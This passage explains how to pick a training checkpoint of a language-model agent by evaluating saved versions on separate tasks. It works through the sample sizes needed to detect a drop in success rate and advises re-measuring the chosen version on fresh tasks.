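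For a language-model agent, a more practical method is to save versions during training and measure each on separate tasks. The plateau in a sigmoid reward can suggest when to look, but the choice of which version to keep should rest on the measurements. Each measurement needs many tasks. With a success rate near 50% and 100 new tasks per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to detect a 5-point fall reliably. With 1,600 tasks per version, the standard error is about 1.8 points. The version with the highest score may owe part of it to luck, so its final success rate needs to be measured on a fresh set of tasks.
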